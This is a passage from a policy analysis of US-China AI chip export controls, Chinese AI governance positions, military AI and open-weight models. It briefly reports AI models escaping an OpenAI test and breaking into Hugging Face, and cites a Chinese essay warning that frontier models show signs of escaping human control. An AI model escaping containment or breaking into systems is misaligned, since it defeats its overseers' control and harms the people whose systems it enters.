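| 2022 | Required licenses to sell China certain advanced chips | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspended for a year a rule that extended controls to companies owned by blacklisted firms | Looser |
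| January 2026 | Began judging license applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal | Looser |
| May 2026 | Stated that sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China also need licenses | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' rental of chips in other countries, and chip sales to five of those countries | Tighter |

The January rule came with many conditions, set out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Exporters must show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and they may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as they ship to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.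 The U.S. government also takes 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The May guidance, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) summarized for the law firm Holland & Knight, covered sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned. The Commerce Department moved to close that gap on November 16. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new rule requires a license for data centers anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies that operate there are exempt.

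The rule sets a fairly low limit on rented computing: 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance. About 760 H200 chips, each rated at about 15,800 units, would reach it. They would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk, so the rule covers data centers much smaller than those that train frontier models. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day.

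### Why both parties want tighter controls

Republicans and Democrats agree that American chips should not strengthen China's military. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told anyone looking for bipartisanship that they had found it. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met any American in either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Both remarks appear in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

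Scott and Warren had different reasons for concern. Scott described a race that would have a winner. Warren also wants to rein in AI development at home, and she accused Nvidia and the Trump administration of putting profit ahead of security. At a hearing in June, several Republicans warned that too many restrictions on American companies could help their Chinese competitors, according to *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026).

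A scandal at Nvidia has made chip export controls a more urgent subject. Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive on November 12 after revelations about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. U.S. officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. American intelligence officials reportedly also suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

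Nobody has publicly proved the spying allegation. The FBI has assessed that U.S. intelligence does not show her to be a Chinese intelligence officer or asset, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with a stake in the case, but it also quoted the U.S. attorney general saying the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang denied sharing secrets with her, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23. John Moolenaar, a House Republican who questioned him in private, still thought his credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit," according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026).

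The smuggling matters more to an international agreement than the alleged spying. Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained the company had followed the law. If enough chips arrive that way, the United States has less to offer China in a negotiation. Inspectors would also have to look for chips missing from legitimate sales records.

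### Do controls help or hurt a deal?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead." Export controls are one of the main ways the administration tries to stay ahead. The United States could also offer to ease its chip restrictions in return for limits on AI.

In November 2025, the United States suspended an export control for one year as part of a trade deal in which China suspended new restrictions on rare earth exports (Federal Register, 2025). The deal had nothing to do with AI safety, but it shows that both governments will bargain over technology controls when they want something enough in return.

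A similar bargain on AI could build on the January rule, which already requires exporters to tell the U.S. government which Chinese companies would use their chips remotely. A future license might also require the buyer to report its large training runs. But Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported. Beijing would probably want something better than the H200 in return, such as more advanced chips or the machines to make them.

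Chinese officials and state media cite the export controls as a reason for distrust. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026), an essay in the November issue of the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. It argues that this has damaged trust between major powers and held up cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The essay is an argument for lifting the controls, so Beijing has reason to exaggerate the damage.

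New restrictions did not derail either of the autumn summits, but a cap on training would be harder to combine with chip controls. The United States would be asking China to limit how it uses its chips while also limiting how many it can buy, and China would probably see both as parts of one effort to hold it back.

Controls will also lose value as a bargaining tool if China learns to make comparable chips. Bessent thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, the United States has time to negotiate, but the controls give China a strong reason to catch up.

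Congress could soon make it harder for a president to offer China advanced chips in exchange for limits on AI. The AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers added to the annual defense bill along with other bills, is meant to let Congress review licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China. A president could then promise Beijing better chips only if Congress was unlikely to block the sales. One solution would be to put the chips and the limits into a single agreement and ask both houses to approve it. Members would then have to decide whether a Chinese promise to accept the limits, with inspections, was worth more than restricting the chips.

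The administration does not always enforce its own controls firmly either. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). So the wish for calm trade relations restrains the rivalry, which still limits cooperation on AI.

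### What China says it wants

China's leaders call for keeping AI under human control and for building more of it. In July, Xi presented four principles for AI at a conference in Shanghai. The first was openness and innovation, and the second was being aware of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable. He brought up human control again at his autumn meetings with Trump.

The *Qiushi* essay went further, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves very quickly, AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Many American supporters of a treaty share this fear. The essay also argued that no country can manage these risks alone.

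Beijing's proposals are more modest. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up article on the journal's website, 求是网, recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, because a full consensus is unlikely soon. Cooperation on these would build trust but do little to prevent loss of control. The article also calls for safety red lines and long-term talks on restraining autonomous weapons, but it does not propose a limit on frontier training.

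China also wants any global arrangement to include help for developing countries, give the UN a central role, and let each country choose its own form of regulation. That last aim is hard to reconcile with a common licensing standard, but countries could still share definitions of an AI incident.

China's economic planning agency announced in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers had warned about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke noted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that a Chinese safety framework also includes a warning that AI may become self-accelerating.

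### Do the words match the practice?

There are good reasons to doubt that China would slow its companies down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the *Qiushi* essay does not call for a slowdown and may express the journal's view rather than a change in policy. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing the kind of AI the essay describes as dangerous. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training."

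According to the post, Chinese companies increasingly expect AI that matches people but not AI that far exceeds them. If so, they might see a ban on superintelligence as harmless, since it would forbid something they don't expect to build. But they would have less reason to accept inspectors in their data centers to enforce it.

The planned law could provide better evidence than speeches, especially if it went beyond China's current rules and covered models that companies use only internally, where self-improving AI is most likely to appear.

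Chinese officials can raise the same doubts about the United States. Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May because he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead." Less than two weeks later he signed one, but it only asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release. American companies are also using AI to build better AI, and no U.S. law stops them.

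In July, AI models escaped an OpenAI test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article on *Qiushi*'s website, 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026) called the incident an example of what happens when a country leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. Zhong Yan also rejected abandoning AI development as an answer. American readers could reply that China has had safety failures too, and that OpenAI at least disclosed this one.

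These doubts on both sides matter most for political commitments to slow down, because neither government could check whether the other was keeping its promise. They matter less for narrow agreements that produce visible results. For instance, monthly tests of an incident channel would soon show each country whether the other answers.

### Military AI and hacking

The United States and China are each unlikely to let the other inspect their military AI. An inspector who could confirm that a targeting system waits for human approval might also learn what it looks for, how quickly it works and how to fool it. The findings would also not stay reliable for long, because an engineer might be able to remove the approval step from the software in minutes, whereas soldiers need weeks to rebuild a dismantled missile.

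Both countries also have existing uses of AI to protect. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, 周力 (Zhou Li, 2026) cited foreign reports that the U.S. military had used generative AI to select targets in Iran, even as the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Zhou saw this as a sign of deep contradictions within the U.S. government over who controls AI. The *Qiushi* essay also warns that AI shortens the time commanders have to decide and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

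Secrecy blocks agreements that depend on inspecting weapons or classified computers. It also weakens limits on civilian AI, since a government could move a forbidden project onto a military base. Governments can still make public promises, like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and give notice of accidents, but each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to detect a broken promise.

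Hacking is even harder to separate from ordinary research. A model that finds a flaw in a power company's software can help engineers fix it or help an attacker shut off the power. Bessent has said that "dangerous" Chinese models are tools for cyberattacks. The *Qiushi* essay describes AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026 but doesn't blame any country.

According to the essay, differing national rules for reporting software flaws also delayed the response when a flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries. A common reporting format would help, but each government may want to keep some flaws secret for its spies to use. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. The United States has its own process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep.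 A narrow agreement might cover flaws that criminals are already using, because those have less value as secrets.

### Models that nobody can recall

Governments cannot recall an open-weight model after its release, even if they agree to. People with enough computing power can also remove its safeguards or train it further.

Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about a dozen could hold the model and leave some memory for running it. That is fewer than the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep outside declared facilities. Rules designed to stop secret training would therefore not stop someone from using a powerful model that already exists.

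Export controls on chips may have made this problem worse. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the parameters allows other organizations to run the model on their own chips. A company that cannot buy enough chips has more reason to do this, so the controls may encourage Chinese companies to release models that nobody can take back.

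China would probably resist a ban on open-weight models. These models help Chinese companies compete with richer American ones, and the Chinese government presents them as something it offers the world. American companies would object too, since Amazon and Meta also release open-weight models. Supporters of open-weight models argue that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them for defense.

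A required delay before release might be easier to accept than a ban. Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters came out 64 days after a closed model first reached its level, so defenders with access to the closed model had about two months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a comparable one. A six-month rule would give them nearly three times as long. Governments could also require tests before release. Both rules would have to cover every country with a capable developer, because a single release makes a model available everywhere.

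### Countries outside the deal

Many countries besides the United States and China matter. The November rule lists five as places from which chips are especially likely to reach unauthorized users. Two of them, Indonesia and Brazil, helped found China's AI organization, WAICO. Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations, and Malaysia is investigating whether companies re-exported chips. Malaysia says it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls, but it also wants data centers, and a strict deal between the United States and China could bring it more business.

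The Gulf states have the money and energy to host frontier training. In November 2025, the United States authorized sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a company in the United Arab Emirates and the same number to one in Saudi Arabia. Either purchase would be enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Washington could make compliance with an AI agreement a condition of future sales, but this would be less effective if the Gulf states could buy Chinese chips good enough to replace Nvidia's.

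American allies control parts of the chip supply chain that an agreement would depend on. The Netherlands and Japan make chipmaking equipment, and lawmakers in Washington want to compel both to match U.S. restrictions on China. That pressure may make them slow to help enforce a second set of rules that they also had no part in writing. Allies with AI companies, such as France, would want a say over any limits on those companies.

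Inspectors who wanted to count new AI chips at the factory would mostly have to go to Taiwan, but Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would almost certainly object to its joining a treaty as a country. The IAEA handles a similar problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities under arrangements that involve the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member of the agency. An AI agreement could do the same if Beijing wanted the agreement enough to tolerate such an arrangement.

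Russia is far behind in building frontier models, but it can use open-weight ones, and it is fighting a war in which both sides use drones with some autonomy. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 countries supported. American and Chinese generals would be reluctant to give up a weapon that Russia kept, so a global limit on military AI looks unlikely without Russia. Its absence would do much less damage to a limit on training, because it has few advanced chips.

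The United States and China could create an incident channel and probably manage a short pause on their own. For a lasting cap on training, the countries that make the chips and those that host large data centers would also have to take part. Limits on open-weight models would require still more countries to join.
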